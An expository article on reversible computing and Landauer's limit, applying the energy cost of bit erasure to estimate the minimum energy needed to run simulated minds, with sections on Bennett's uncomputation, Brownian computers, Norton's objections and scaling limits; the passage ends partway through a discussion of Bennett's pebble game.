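# Reversible computing and the energy cost of running minds

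## The energy price of a bit and the limit it seems to set on minds

Reversible computing is the design of computers that discard no information as they run, so that the machine's state at any moment is enough to work out its state just before. Ordinary computers constantly overwrite their memory, and each new value erases the old one. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that this loss of information releases heat, and that no improvement in engineering can reduce that heat to zero. The minimum is many orders of magnitude below what practical devices give off. But it still limits how little energy such computing can use, and if thinking is something a computer can do, the same limit may apply to thinking.

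Brains and computers both turn a lot of energy into heat. Machta, in *The Energy Cost of Computing*, asks how much of that heat physics requires and how much comes from the constraints of engineering and biology. If running a mind for one second takes some minimum amount of energy, then a finite supply of energy can run only so many minds for only so long, which also limits how much suffering it could sustain. A computer that could run a mind on less than that minimum might remove these limits.

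### One particle in a divided box

A bit has one of two values, 0 or 1. To store one, a machine needs something physical that can stay in either of two states. Sagawa (2017), in *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information*, uses a very simple memory, a box with a wall down the middle and a single particle inside, jostled by surroundings at a fixed temperature T. The memory holds 0 when the particle is on the left and 1 when it is on the right.

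Erasure means setting the bit to a fixed value whatever it was before, so that nobody could recover the old value from the machine. Landauer pictured the particle in one of two wells with a hump between them, and the task as getting it into the right-hand well. This would use up no energy if the computer could treat the two starting positions differently. It would leave a particle in the right-hand well alone, and push one in the left-hand well over the hump, recovering the energy of the push as the particle rolled down the far side. But a computer applies the same procedure regardless of the data, and no single push can do both jobs without friction. The laws of mechanics work equally well backward, so a frictionless push that brought both starting positions to one end would, in reverse, take one starting position to two different ends, and mechanics allows only one. The device therefore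 needs some friction, which makes heat.

The minimum heat released by erasing a bit can be calculated from entropy, S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements a system might be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A particle that might be in either half of the box has twice as many positions open to it as one confined to the left half, so erasure halves W and lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means they take in at least kT ln 2 of heat.

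Sagawa's box shows a way of paying exactly that. The particle starts out equally likely to be on either side. Pull out the wall, and the odds stay as they were. Then push a piston in from the right, very slowly, until it reaches the middle. The particle is now on the left, wherever it began, and the bit reads 0. The piston has had to work against the knocks of the particle, which acts as a gas with a pressure of kT/V in a volume V. Squeezing this gas from the full volume to half of it takes

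W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

where W now stands for work and the integral runs from half the volume to the whole. The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of the work leaves as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 4.2 kelvin, where liquid helium boils, it is about 4 × 10^-23 joules. This minimum is the Landauer cost of a bit. For a sense of scale, American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* (2017) imagines a room-temperature machine with a trillion transistors, each switching a trillion times a second; at one Landauer cost per switch it would give off about 3 kilowatts.

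The figure holds for a memory with two equal halves and a bit as likely to be 0 as 1. Other operations have their own minimum. The AND gate, which takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, destroys slightly more than one bit. By Sagawa's figures, its entropy falls by (3/4) ln 3 for random inputs, so its minimum heat is about 0.82 kT, compared with 0.69 kT for erasing one random bit. The minimum for erasure drops if one value is more common than the other or neighbouring bits tend to agree, but Landauer pointed out that only a reset procedure designed to exploit the pattern can achieve this reduction.

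That last point has caused some argument, because the bits inside a running program are not random. Each follows from the program's starting state. The philosopher of physics Orly Shenker concluded from this that the principle does not apply to deterministic computers. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, replied that whether it applies depends on what the reset step is able to do. In the box example, pulling out the wall lets the particle spread into twice the space, even if someone could have predicted which side it was on. The entropy rises by k ln 2 with no work gained in return, and squeezing the particle back takes the full amount of work. On this view, an ordinary computer uses this energy even when it erases data it could in principle have predicted. Bennett largely agreed with another objection, from the philosophers John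 Earman and John Norton, that the principle only restates the second law, but he thought it useful anyway. Their objection doesn't affect the argument for a limit on minds, which could rest on the second law instead.

The word "reversible" has two meanings in this subject. A computation is logically reversible if each state has only one possible predecessor. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, is logically reversible, but erasure and AND are not. A physical process is thermodynamically reversible if it creates no net entropy, so that the work spent can be recovered. The slow piston is thermodynamically reversible even though the erasure it performs is logically irreversible. If the piston is let out again just as slowly, the particle pushes it back and returns kT ln 2 of work, but the bit becomes random again and its old value is not restored. A faster piston gives off more than kT ln 2, and the excess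 reflects entropy production and can't be recovered. A logically reversible step can also waste energy, because hasty or leaky hardware does so on any operation. *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility* states that neither property implies the other.

### From bits to minds

Take as a unit the mind-second, one second of subjective experience of one human-like mind. Suppose that each mind-second needs at least n erasures. Each then costs at least n × kT ln 2, and a supply of energy E pays for at most

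E / (n × kT ln 2)

mind-seconds. The energy in question is energy that can do work. Erasure does not destroy it, but turns it into heat at the temperature of the surroundings, where it is of no further use. With a finite E and a fixed T the number of mind-seconds is finite, and so is the total of suffering, provided that a single second of one mind can only be so bad. The proviso is easy to overlook. Without some ceiling on intensity, a count of mind-seconds says nothing about the total.

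The argument has three premises: minds can run on computers, experience scales with computation, and computation requires erasure.

"Minds can run on computers" here means that a machine carrying out the right computation would have experiences, which is a stronger claim than that it would behave as if it had them. The scaling premise rules out getting more experience from the same operations. If one run of a program could count as a thousand minds, or if a thousand identical runs counted as one, the division above would give the wrong answer. Both premises are philosophical, and no measurement of heat is evidence for or against them. The claim that computation requires erasure, by contrast, belongs to physics and computer science, where proofs and experiments can settle a good deal, and it is the one that reversible computing challenges.

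### What a mind would cost at the limit

Nobody knows how many bit erasures it takes to run a mind for one second, but there are estimates of how much computation a brain does. For one such estimate, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts. Carlsmith counts floating-point operations, each a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. The main method starts from the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 events a second. At 1 to 100 operations per event, the brain does 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith judges that this range is also wide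 enough to cover the firing of cells and learning.

Within that range, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10 percent. He acknowledges that these are back-of-the-envelope numbers. He is also estimating only how much computing a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. Applying his estimates to experience depends on the first two premises.

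An operation erases more than one bit. Arithmetic that turns two n-bit numbers into one n-bit number erases at least n bits, unless the machine keeps one of the inputs, and the intermediate steps erase more. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient current multiplier design erases 8n² bits per multiplication, or 512 for 8-bit numbers. So 100 bits per operation is a moderate guess.

A mind that performs 10^15 operations a second and erases 100 bits in each erases 10^17 bits a second. At 300 kelvin, the Landauer minimum for that rate is about 0.3 milliwatts. (The 100 bits is an assumption made for illustration, and the power figures here and in the table below are new calculations, not Carlsmith's.) A living brain uses about 20 watts, some 70,000 times as much. One kilowatt-hour would run a brain for 50 hours, or the imagined mind at the Landauer limit for about 400 years.

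The result is a product of the assumptions, so an error in any one of them throws it off by the same factor. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Erasures per second | Minimum power |
|---|---|---|
| None (10^15 operations a second, 100 bits each, 300 K) | 10^17 | 0.29 milliwatts |
| 10^13 operations a second | 10^15 | 2.9 microwatts |
| 10^17 operations a second | 10^19 | 29 milliwatts |
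| 10^21 operations a second | 10^23 | 290 watts |
| 8 bits erased per operation | 8 × 10^15 | 23 microwatts |
| 512 bits erased per operation | 5 × 10^17 | 1.5 milliwatts |
| Surroundings at 4.2 K | 10^17 | 4 microwatts |

Raising both assumptions, to 10^17 operations a second and 512 bits per operation, gives 0.15 watts, still less than a hundredth of what the brain uses. Only the row for 10^21 operations a second exceeds 20 watts, and it cannot describe the brain. Carlsmith calculates that 20 watts at body temperature would allow at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second, and the row assumes more than ten times that. A brain that did the equivalent of 10^21 operations a second would have to erase far fewer than 100 bits per operation.

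Cooling a machine saves energy only if its surroundings are cold too. A machine held at 4.2 kelvin in a 300-kelvin room needs a refrigerator, and even a perfect one would use about 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat. That brings the total power back to 0.29 milliwatts.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, suggests that counting logic-gate operations might be better than counting operations per second. Counting gates would remove the need to guess how many bits each operation loses, because each simple gate loses a known number. Frank thinks it reasonable to use Landauer's principle to set an upper limit on the number of erasures in the brain, but he is reluctant to infer from that limit how much computing it would take to match a brain.

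The brain uses about 20 watts, and most of its signalling takes far more energy than this limit requires. Carlsmith puts the heat from a single spike of a cortical cell at 10^10 to 10^11 kT, and reports the physicist David Wolpert's view that the spike passes on only one bit. Frank sees no sign of anything like reversible computing in biology. He does allow that some slow chemical processes in the brain might run close to thermodynamic reversibility and play a part in cognition, as there is no evidence either way. The brain's power consumption is therefore a poor guide to the minimum energy a mind needs.

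On almost any of these assumptions, then, a mind at the Landauer limit needs little energy. But at four hundred years per kilowatt-hour, even a galaxy's supply of energy would run it for a finite number of years. The bound would disappear only if the third premise were false.

Landauer defended that premise. He knew that a device with three inputs and three outputs can compute AND and keep enough information about its inputs to be logically reversible. But he objected to building a whole computer this way. Every step would leave behind information about intermediate results, which would clutter the memory during a long program. The machine would also need a fresh 0 for each AND, and setting those cells to 0 beforehand is itself erasure. He concluded that a machine that avoided erasure would not be a useful computer. Twelve years later, his IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way for a machine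 to clear its intermediate results without erasing them.

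## How a computation can avoid erasing anything

When an AND gate returns 0, the output doesn't show whether its inputs were 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. Fredkin and Toffoli (1982), in *Conservative Logic*, put the average loss for random inputs at 1.189 bits, which is equivalent to Sagawa's 0.82 kT. (Their figure is for NAND, which is AND with its output flipped and loses the same amount.) To keep this information, a gate needs extra outputs that distinguish the three cases. One extra bit has only two values, so the gate needs two extra bits, or three outputs in all. It also needs three inputs, because a reversible gate pairs each input pattern with exactly one output pattern. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, suspected that these extra inputs and outputs were part of why people took so long to see that computers could do without irreversible logic.

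### Two reversible gates

The two standard reversible gates are named after Tommaso Toffoli and Edward Fredkin, who worked on reversible logic at MIT. The Toffoli gate leaves its first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if both of them are 1. The Fredkin gate leaves its first bit unchanged and swaps the other two only if that bit is 0.

| Input | Toffoli gate output | Fredkin gate output |
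|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 010 |
| 010 | 010 | 001 |
| 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 110 | 111 | 110 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 |

Each output column contains all eight patterns once, so the output always determines the input. Each gate is its own inverse, so applying it twice restores the original bits. The Fredkin gate also never changes the number of 1s, which is useful in a machine whose 1s are physical objects.

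A Toffoli gate computes AND when the inputs a and b go in the first two places and a blank cell, holding 0, goes in the third. Only the rows for 000, 010, 100 and 110 can then occur, and the third bit comes out as 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the third cell starts at 1 instead, the gate computes NAND, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. A Fredkin gate with a as the switch, b in second place and 0 in third returns a, then a AND b, then (NOT a) AND b. The last bit is garbage, an unneeded intermediate result that the machine has to keep because throwing it away would be erasure.

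Fredkin and Toffoli rebuild conventional circuits gate by gate from reversible gates, so reversible logic can compute anything that ordinary logic can. But a direct translation has the problem Landauer had objected to, because it uses up blank cells and produces garbage roughly in proportion to the number of gates.

### Compute, copy, uncompute

In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Bennett showed how a machine can get rid of the garbage. His proof is about Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time. A suitable Turing machine can run any program that an ordinary computer can. Bennett's machine has three tapes and works in three stages.

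In the first stage, the machine runs the original program on the working tape. Each time it applies a rule, it writes the rule's number on the history tape. The machine's present state and the last number on the history tape are enough to work out the previous state. In the second stage, the machine copies the output onto the third tape, which is blank. Copying onto blank tape loses no information and needs no history. In the third stage, called uncomputation, the machine goes back through the history, undoing each rule and blanking its entry, until the history tape is empty and the working tape holds the original input again. This also removes the output from the working tape, which is why the machine copied it first.

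The machine can blank its history tape without erasing information because the tape's contents follow from the program and the input, both of which the machine still has. It could not do this with a tape of truly random digits.

A small example (not one of Bennett's) computes a AND b AND c from those three input bits, using two scratch cells, h and w, and an output cell. The copying step flips the output cell if w is 1, and every other step is a Toffoli gate.

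| Stage | Operation | a b c | h | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | Flip h if a and b are both 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | Flip w if h and c are both 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy | Flip the output if w is 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncompute | Flip w if h and c are both 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncompute | Flip h if a and b are both 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

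If c is 0 instead, h still goes to 1 and back, while w and the output stay at 0. The same five operations work for all eight inputs. Setting h and w to 0 directly would produce the same final row, but a reset circuit that doesn't use a, b and c has to treat h and w as unknown bits and dissipate at least the Landauer minimum of energy for each.

Bennett's machine is not much slower than the original. If a program takes n steps and produces an output of length l, the reversible version takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps. The 4n comes from splitting each original step into a write and a move, then going through all of them once forward and once backward. Memory is the bigger problem, because the history needs a square for every step of the program, and the known ways of shortening it take extra time. But the history squares are blank again at the end, so the machine can reuse them after preparing them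 once. This answers Landauer's complaint about the supply of fresh 0s.

Yves Lecerf also wrote about reversible Turing machines, in a 1963 French paper that Machta lists, and Fredkin independently found a version of Bennett's method for logic circuits. In the circuit version, signals pass through a network of gates, a small device copies the result, and the signals then pass through the network's mirror image, which undoes the computation. Most functions of m input bits need a number of gates that grows exponentially with m, so discarding the garbage would dissipate something like 2^m times kT of energy. Fredkin and Toffoli calculate that with the mirror image, a user who no longer needs the input has at most m bits to discard.

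### The input stays behind

Those m bits account for the remaining energy use. A reversible machine that computes a function f takes an input x and finishes with both x and f(x). It generally has to keep x because f(x) may not be enough to recover it. For example, AND gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so a machine that finished with only the 0 would have lost the information about which pair it started with.

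If f never gives the same output for two different inputs, the machine can sometimes dispose of x. Bennett's method needs a second program that works out x from f(x). After the usual three stages, the machine holds x and f(x). It runs the second program on f(x), turning it into another x and leaving a history. The machine now has two identical copies of x and can clear one by flipping its bits wherever the other has a 1. Running the second program backward then turns the remaining x into f(x) and blanks the history, leaving only f(x).

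Reversibly turning x into f(x), with nothing left over, takes at least as long as computing the inverse, which may be impractically slow. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert are called one-way functions. (Multiplication is a candidate; no one has proved that any exist.) Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, explain why a better reversible design can't avoid this problem. If a reversible circuit could turn x into f(x), with nothing left over, about as quickly as an ordinary computer calculates f, anyone could run it backward to get x from f(x) just as quickly, and f would not be one-way.

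With a one-way function f, the machine must store the input x indefinitely, spend energy to erase it, or keep it until a larger computation runs in reverse past the step that computed f. Keeping one old input does little harm, but a machine that computes f repeatedly will eventually need the space and have to spend energy erasing old inputs.

The energy a machine needs to clear data depends on whether it has a practical way to derive that data from something else. Bennett compares three kinds of tape. The first million binary digits of pi look random, but a reversible computer could turn them into zeros using almost no energy by running a program for pi backward. No such program exists for a million coin tosses, so clearing them takes the full million times kT ln 2. If a machine had seven identical copies of the coin-toss tape, it could blank six by subtracting the seventh from each, but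 it could not cancel the seventh.

The minimum energy that a computation must lose as heat therefore depends on how many bits come in from outside and how many the user discards, regardless of the number of steps in between. For a long computation on a small input, this minimum is tiny. This seriously undermines the premise that computation requires erasure. But so far the result is only about logic, and it leaves open whether any physical device could carry out the steps without giving off heat.

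### Billiard balls and Brownian motion

Fredkin and Toffoli described an idealized machine that could compute at full speed without erasing anything or dissipating any energy. Identical hard balls travel across a flat table at the same speed. A ball at a given place and time stands for 1, and the absence of a ball stands for 0. Where two paths cross, balls arriving together bounce off each other onto new paths, and a ball arriving alone goes straight on. A ball appears on one of the new paths only if both balls arrived, so that path gives the AND of the two inputs. A ball that goes straight on shows that one input was 1 and the other 0. With fixed mirrors to steer and delay the balls, these collisions are enough to build a Fredkin gate, and any circuit can be built from Fredkin gates.

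The billiard-ball computer needs perfectly elastic collisions, a perfect starting position and complete isolation from its surroundings. Because the balls are round, an error in position or velocity roughly doubles at every collision. Bennett starts from an error of one part in 10^15, about the least that quantum uncertainty would allow for real billiard balls, and finds that the paths become unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Even with perfect balls and perfect aim, the changing gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the motion within a few hundred collisions. The balls' paths would have to be corrected every few collisions, which dissipates energy. Fredkin and Toffoli left the problem of noise open, though they pointed to superconducting systems, where engineers already achieve very good isolation.

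Bennett's alternative is a Brownian computer, which uses the random jostling of heat to move its parts. The parts interlock so that the jostling can only carry them back and forth along the path of the computation, and a small push makes forward steps slightly more common than backward ones. Living cells contain something similar in RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. In bacteria, it adds about 30 letters a second, dissipates about 20 kT for each, and makes less than one mistake in ten thousand. The reaction is reversible, and a chemist can slow it in the laboratory by changing the concentrations of the raw materials. If these were only 10 percent above equilibrium, the enzyme would take 11 steps forward for every 10 back, and dissipation would fall to about 0.1 kT per net forward step. The backward steps do no damage because the enzyme later redoes the steps it reversed.

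This design tolerates noise, but the computation must be logically reversible, or nearly so. In an ordinary program, a backward step can lead into states that the computation never passed through, and these typically outnumber the intended ones by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The machine would wander among them unless something pushed it forward with about kT ln 2 of energy per step, which is the same as Landauer's figure. A reversible program has only one path backward, so any forward push is enough. With no push, a computation of n steps takes about n² random moves, and with a weak push, its speed is proportional to the energy used per step.

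The parts must also be accurate. Every move risks an error, including the forward and backward moves that cancel out. If an enzyme makes one mistake in 10,000 moves, then at 0.1 kT per step it would make about one mistake per 1,000 steps of net progress. At 0.0001 kT per step, its copies would be useless. Bennett saw no thermodynamic limit to how accurate better hardware could be. He also sketched a Brownian computer made of rigid, frictionless clockwork, which cannot make this kind of error.

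### Norton's objections

The philosopher of science John Norton disputes Bennett's account of these machines. Norton (2013), in *Brownian Computation Is Thermodynamically Irreversible*, first points out that Bennett never specified all the parts of the clockwork computer, so its very possibility is a conjecture. His main argument grants that it could work. A machine released at the first step of its computation spreads out over all n steps, much as a single gas molecule let out of a small box spreads through a space n times as large. No work comes out, and the entropy rises by

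k ln(nV) − k ln V = k ln n,

where V is the volume of the small box. This is an uncontrolled expansion, a textbook example of an irreversible process. A trap to hold the machine at its final step creates more entropy, and so does a push to speed it up.

Norton's argument seems right about the process as a whole, but the entropy created is small. For a computation of n = 10^15 steps, k ln n is about 35k, the same as for erasing 50 bits (a new calculation). An ordinary computer that erased one bit per step would erase 10^15 bits. Most of the energy a Brownian computer dissipates comes from the push that drives it forward, without which it would need about 10^30 moves to get through those steps. Norton's k ln n is consistent with Bennett's claim, which was only that the energy per step can be as small as one likes if the machine runs slowly enough.

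Bennett's original account also omits the step of returning the machine to its starting point for the next job. Condon and colleagues cite a 2024 design that never needs resetting and is likely to be in a state showing the answer even when nothing drives it forward. In *On Brownian computation*, Norton (2014) proposes a modified procedure that comes as close to reversibility as thermal fluctuations allow.

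Norton makes a more general argument in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, which would be a more serious problem for reversible computing. He says that fluctuations prevent any thermodynamically reversible process from reaching completion at the molecular scale. To finish with reasonable probability, a step has to create more than k ln 2 of entropy, whether or not it erases anything. If a computer had to complete each step before beginning the next, reversible logic would save no energy, and running a mind on a reversible machine would dissipate at least the Landauer minimum at every step.

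Norton himself identifies an exception to his no-go argument. A Brownian computer runs all its steps together as one continuous process, so only the end of the computation has to be secured, and the energy for this is needed only once. According to Bennett's formula, with a push of 0.01 kT per step, about 5.7 kT of extra energy at the last step gives a 95 percent chance of finding the machine in its final state, however long the computation was. The no-go argument therefore applies only to machines that secure each tiny step separately.

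### Heat released and work lost

Norton also denies that anyone has proved Landauer's principle. *Going Round in Circles*, a 2014 paper in the dispute, defines the principle as the claim that no thermodynamically reversible process can carry out a logically irreversible operation. Norton's critics offered a proof of this, based on an analysis of what it means for a physical device to implement a computation. He objected to the physical processes the proof relies on, and they replied that he had not shown how to erase a bit reversibly.

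Taken literally, the principle in that form is too strong. As the slow piston showed, a device can erase a random bit and create no net entropy. Condon and colleagues approach the matter through stochastic thermodynamics, a branch of physics from the last few decades that deals with systems far from equilibrium. Their basic equation separates two quantities that the literature on reversible computing has often run together:

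entropy production = heat released − (entropy before − entropy after).

All terms are in the same unit, with 1 bit of entropy corresponding to kT ln 2 of heat. The difference in brackets is how much the memory's entropy falls, which is the minimum heat the operation must release under Landauer's principle. Entropy production is the heat the device releases beyond that minimum, and it cannot be negative.

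When the slow piston erases a bit, it releases the Landauer minimum of heat but produces no entropy, because letting the bit become random again draws that heat back and returns it as work. A finite supply of energy therefore limits the total entropy produced. Counting erasures gives the right limit only if nothing offsets the heat they release.

An ordinary computer usually resets a bit without using related data. Condon and colleagues imagine that Eve sends copies of a random bit to Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate. Alice then sets her copy to 0. The step as a whole is logically reversible, because Bob still has the bit. But Alice has no access to Bob's copy, so she has to erase hers as an unknown bit and release kT ln 2 of heat. Since the combined entropy of the two copies has not changed, all of that heat is entropy production. The same is true of the scratch cell h in the earlier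 example if a circuit resets it without using a and b, and of most of what a deterministic program overwrites. The correction therefore does little to help an ordinary computer. It mostly changes the reason for avoiding erasure, which is now that a reset that ignores related data wastes work that uncomputation could have saved.

Condon and colleagues also show that the arrangement of a circuit can matter as much as its gates. They calculate the entropy produced when a circuit finds the AND of n random bits and then clears its memory. If the circuit combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, the entropy produced grows in proportion to n. If it takes the bits one after another, the total stays below a fixed amount, however large n is. This is because the running result is almost certainly 0 after the first few bits, and a device designed for those odds can clear it while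 producing almost no entropy. The one-at-a-time circuit is slower, taking about n rounds, while pairing takes only about log n. These results assume that the circuits run infinitely slowly and that engineers could build any gate the second law allows, which Condon and colleagues themselves compare to the physicist's proverbial spherical cow.

### Gates for the inputs that occur

If the heat a gate must release depends on which inputs can arise, the gate need not be reversible for all of them. Michael Frank of Sandia based what he calls generalized reversible computing on this idea. For example, a gate simpler than Toffoli's sets its third cell to a AND b, whatever was there before. It is not reversible, since 000 and 001 both become 000. But if the rest of the circuit guarantees that the third cell is blank, only four inputs ever arrive, and they lead to four different outputs. Frank calls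 such an operation conditionally reversible. It can release arbitrarily little heat if the guarantee holds, and it may be easier to build than a network of Toffoli gates.

*A Compositional Account of Generalized Reversible Computing* (Chanavat and Srinivasan, 2025) restates the theory in stricter mathematical terms. A computer treats many physical states as the same computational state. For instance, a wire still reads as 1 at slightly different voltages. Uncertainty about the machine is partly about which computational state it is in and partly about physical details that don't affect that state. Information that moves from the computational state into those details is lost to the computation and soon ends up as heat. Frank's central theorem states that a deterministic operation avoids this transfer if and only if it is conditionally reversible for the states that actually occur.

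Chanavat and Srinivasan prove a version of the theorem using category theory, a branch of mathematics well suited to describing how processes fit together. They wanted to know when conditionally reversible operations combine into a larger one, which Frank's set-based version leaves unclear. This matters because engineers build circuits by joining gates. Two conditionally reversible gates in a row make a conditionally reversible circuit only if the second is reversible for every output the first can produce. In the AND example, the third cell has to be blank each time the gate operates, so the circuit still needs uncomputation to clear it.

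## The costs that remain in finite time and finite memory

Uncomputation adds steps, and each step on a real machine takes time and loses some energy. A designer can make the energy lost in a reversible step as small as desired, but only by running the machine more slowly. A machine with a deadline, a fixed amount of memory, or parts that sometimes fail will still release some heat.

### Slower steps lose less

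Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, study machines that stay in contact with warm surroundings while an external clock drives each operation over a fixed time τ. If the clock is slow, one reversible operation loses about

energy per operation = β/τ,

where β depends on the device and the operation. Friction in a thick fluid follows the same rule. The drag on a slowly moving object is proportional to its speed, so moving it a given distance at half the speed takes half the energy.

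Halving the machine's speed doubles τ, so each operation loses half as much energy. The machine also performs half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. A given job takes twice as long and therefore uses half the energy. Running a simulated mind at half speed would likewise halve the energy per mind-second, meaning a second of experienced time.

The same rule applies to Bennett's Brownian computer. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley 2020), a series of three papers on the physical limits of reversible computers, describes the push on such a machine by its bias b, the share of moves that go forward minus the share that go backward. A machine that makes r moves a second has a net speed of br, and for small b it loses about 2b kT per net step. For the slowed copying enzyme, b is 1/21, so the formula gives 0.095 kT, in line with Bennett's figure.

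The formula also shows how far a supply of energy goes when time is limited. If M identical machines share a job of N operations and have a time t to finish it, each operation can take Mt/N, and the total loss is βN²/(Mt). An energy supply E therefore pays for

N = √(EMt/β)

operations (a new calculation). Four times the energy buys only twice as many operations in the same time. But the same energy could pay for any number of operations if there were no limit on time or on the number of machines.

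Erasing a bit in a finite time τ also takes extra energy. Theoretical models of slow erasure give a total of kT ln 2 + α/τ, where α is another constant of the device. A slower clock shrinks only the second term. Both formulas hold only for slow operation. At higher speeds, the energy lost depends on how the device moves and how it can be controlled.

Earley argues that no computer kept running at a steady speed, classical or quantum, can do fundamentally better than an energy loss proportional to its speed. A possible exception is a quantum system with no thermal contact with its surroundings, where theory predicts that the loss falls exponentially as the switching time τ increases. But calculations by Pidaparthi and Lent, which Earley cites, show that with some thermal contact the loss again falls only as 1/τ. Earley doubts that engineers could exploit the exception outside a very narrow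 range of conditions.

### Larger machines with slower parts

A designer can make up for slow parts by using more of them, but the machine then needs enough surface to take in power and shed heat. If only a limited amount of power can pass through each square metre, the total power is at most proportional to the surface area A. A computer that erases bits loses at least a fixed amount of energy per step, so its total speed is also at most proportional to A. In a large machine, only enough material to fill an outer shell can compute at any time, and the rest must stay idle.

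A reversible computer can use its whole volume V. Suppose it has N parts that each take s steps a second. The energy lost per step is proportional to s, so the power is proportional to Ns². For a fixed power P, the total speed Ns is proportional to √(PN). Since P grows with the surface area A and N with the volume, total speed grows as √(AV). For a sphere of radius R, this is R^(5/2), compared with R² for a computer that erases. Frank had found this scaling earlier, and Earley proves that no computer can exceed it at temperatures above absolute zero.

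Earley considers a sphere one metre in radius, packed with molecular parts 10 nanometres across. Each part makes one move a second, forward or backward, and the surface can shed 500 watts per square metre, which allows a bias of about 0.4. The table extends the example to larger spheres at 300 kelvin and compares them with machines that erase one bit per step at the Landauer limit. Its figures are new calculations from Earley's formulas.

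| Radius | Net steps per part per second | Loss per step | Total steps per second, reversible | Total steps per second, erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.41 | 0.88 kT | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| 100 metres | 0.043 | 0.085 kT | 1.8 × 10^29 | 2.2 × 10^28 |
| 10 kilometres | 0.0043 | 0.0085 kT | 1.8 × 10^34 | 2.2 × 10^32 |

The one-metre reversible machine is slightly slower than the erasing machine, because its parts run fast enough to lose more energy than the Landauer minimum at each step. At 100 metres, the reversible machine is about eight times faster, though each of its parts takes 23 seconds to advance one step. The comparison favours the erasing machine because it assumes erasure at exactly the Landauer limit, which no device can achieve in a finite time.

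These figures assume that the parts work independently. In the second paper of the series, Earley considers parts that have to exchange data, and compares them to two wagons on crossing tracks. Each wagon controls the other's barrier, so both have to be at the crossing at the same moment to get through. In an ordinary computer, the part that arrives first waits. Waiting is not reversible, because if the motion ran backward, nothing would determine when the part should leave. The early wagon therefore wanders back and forth near the crossing. The chance of finding one wagon there is about b, so the chance of finding both is about b². In the 100-metre sphere, an exchange would take roughly nine minutes.

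As a machine grows, b² shrinks in proportion to A/V. If every step needed an exchange, the total speed would again be proportional to A, and the reversible machine would lose its scaling advantage. A simulated brain might come close to this worst case, since brain cells signal to one another constantly. Earley suggests letting only a limited number of parts communicate at any time, so that each gets a larger share of the energy. Another option is a quantum machine that does the work of all its parts in turn, much as an ordinary processor switches between programs.

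Sharing memory causes a similar problem. Parts this small can hold very little, so they would have to borrow blank memory from a common pool and return it later. In the third paper, Earley shows that each withdrawal makes the next one harder, and soon a weak push cannot drive it. In the simplest design, where the memory units float freely, the parts can change the amount in the pool by a fraction of only about 2b, which is less than 9 percent in the 100-metre sphere. Earley found no arrangement that avoided needing extra energy. He proposes a chemical mechanism that gradually stores energy from the weak push until it has enough for a withdrawal. This slows the system about as much as communication does.

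The scaling laws hold up to very large sizes. A solid sphere with the density of water would risk collapsing into a black hole at a radius of about 4 × 10^11 metres, or 2.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A larger computer would have to be a hollow shell, and at still larger sizes the reversible machine's advantage would disappear.

### Saving memory with checkpoints

Bennett's 1973 machine keeps a record of each step until it uncomputes that step. In 1989 he published a method that needs far less memory, because it saves only occasional checkpoints, which are copies of the computation's complete state, and recalculates the rest when needed. Computer scientists analyse this method as a game played with pebbles on a row of squares, with rules set out in Knill's *An Analysis of Bennett's Pebble Game* (1995). Each square stands for one segment of the computation, and a pebble on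 it stands for a checkpoint saved at the end of that segment. The player may add or remove a pebble only if the previous square has one, except on the first square, where either move is always allowed because the machine keeps its input. Adding a pebble means running a segment forward from the previous checkpoint, and removing one means uncomputing the segment. The board starts empty and must end with a single pebble, on the last square.

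A player with n pebbles can cross n squares in 2n − 1 moves, by filling the row and then clearing it from the far end. With fewer pebbles, the player has to pick some up along the way and put them down again later. For example, three pebbles are enough to cross four squares. If +2 means adding a pebble to square 2 and −2 means removing it, the moves are

+1, +2, −1, +3, +4, −3, +1, −2, −1.

This takes nine moves, compared with seven for a player with four pebbles. The two extra moves are clearing square 1 early to free a pebble and refilling it later, because square 2 can be cleared only while square 1 holds a pebble.

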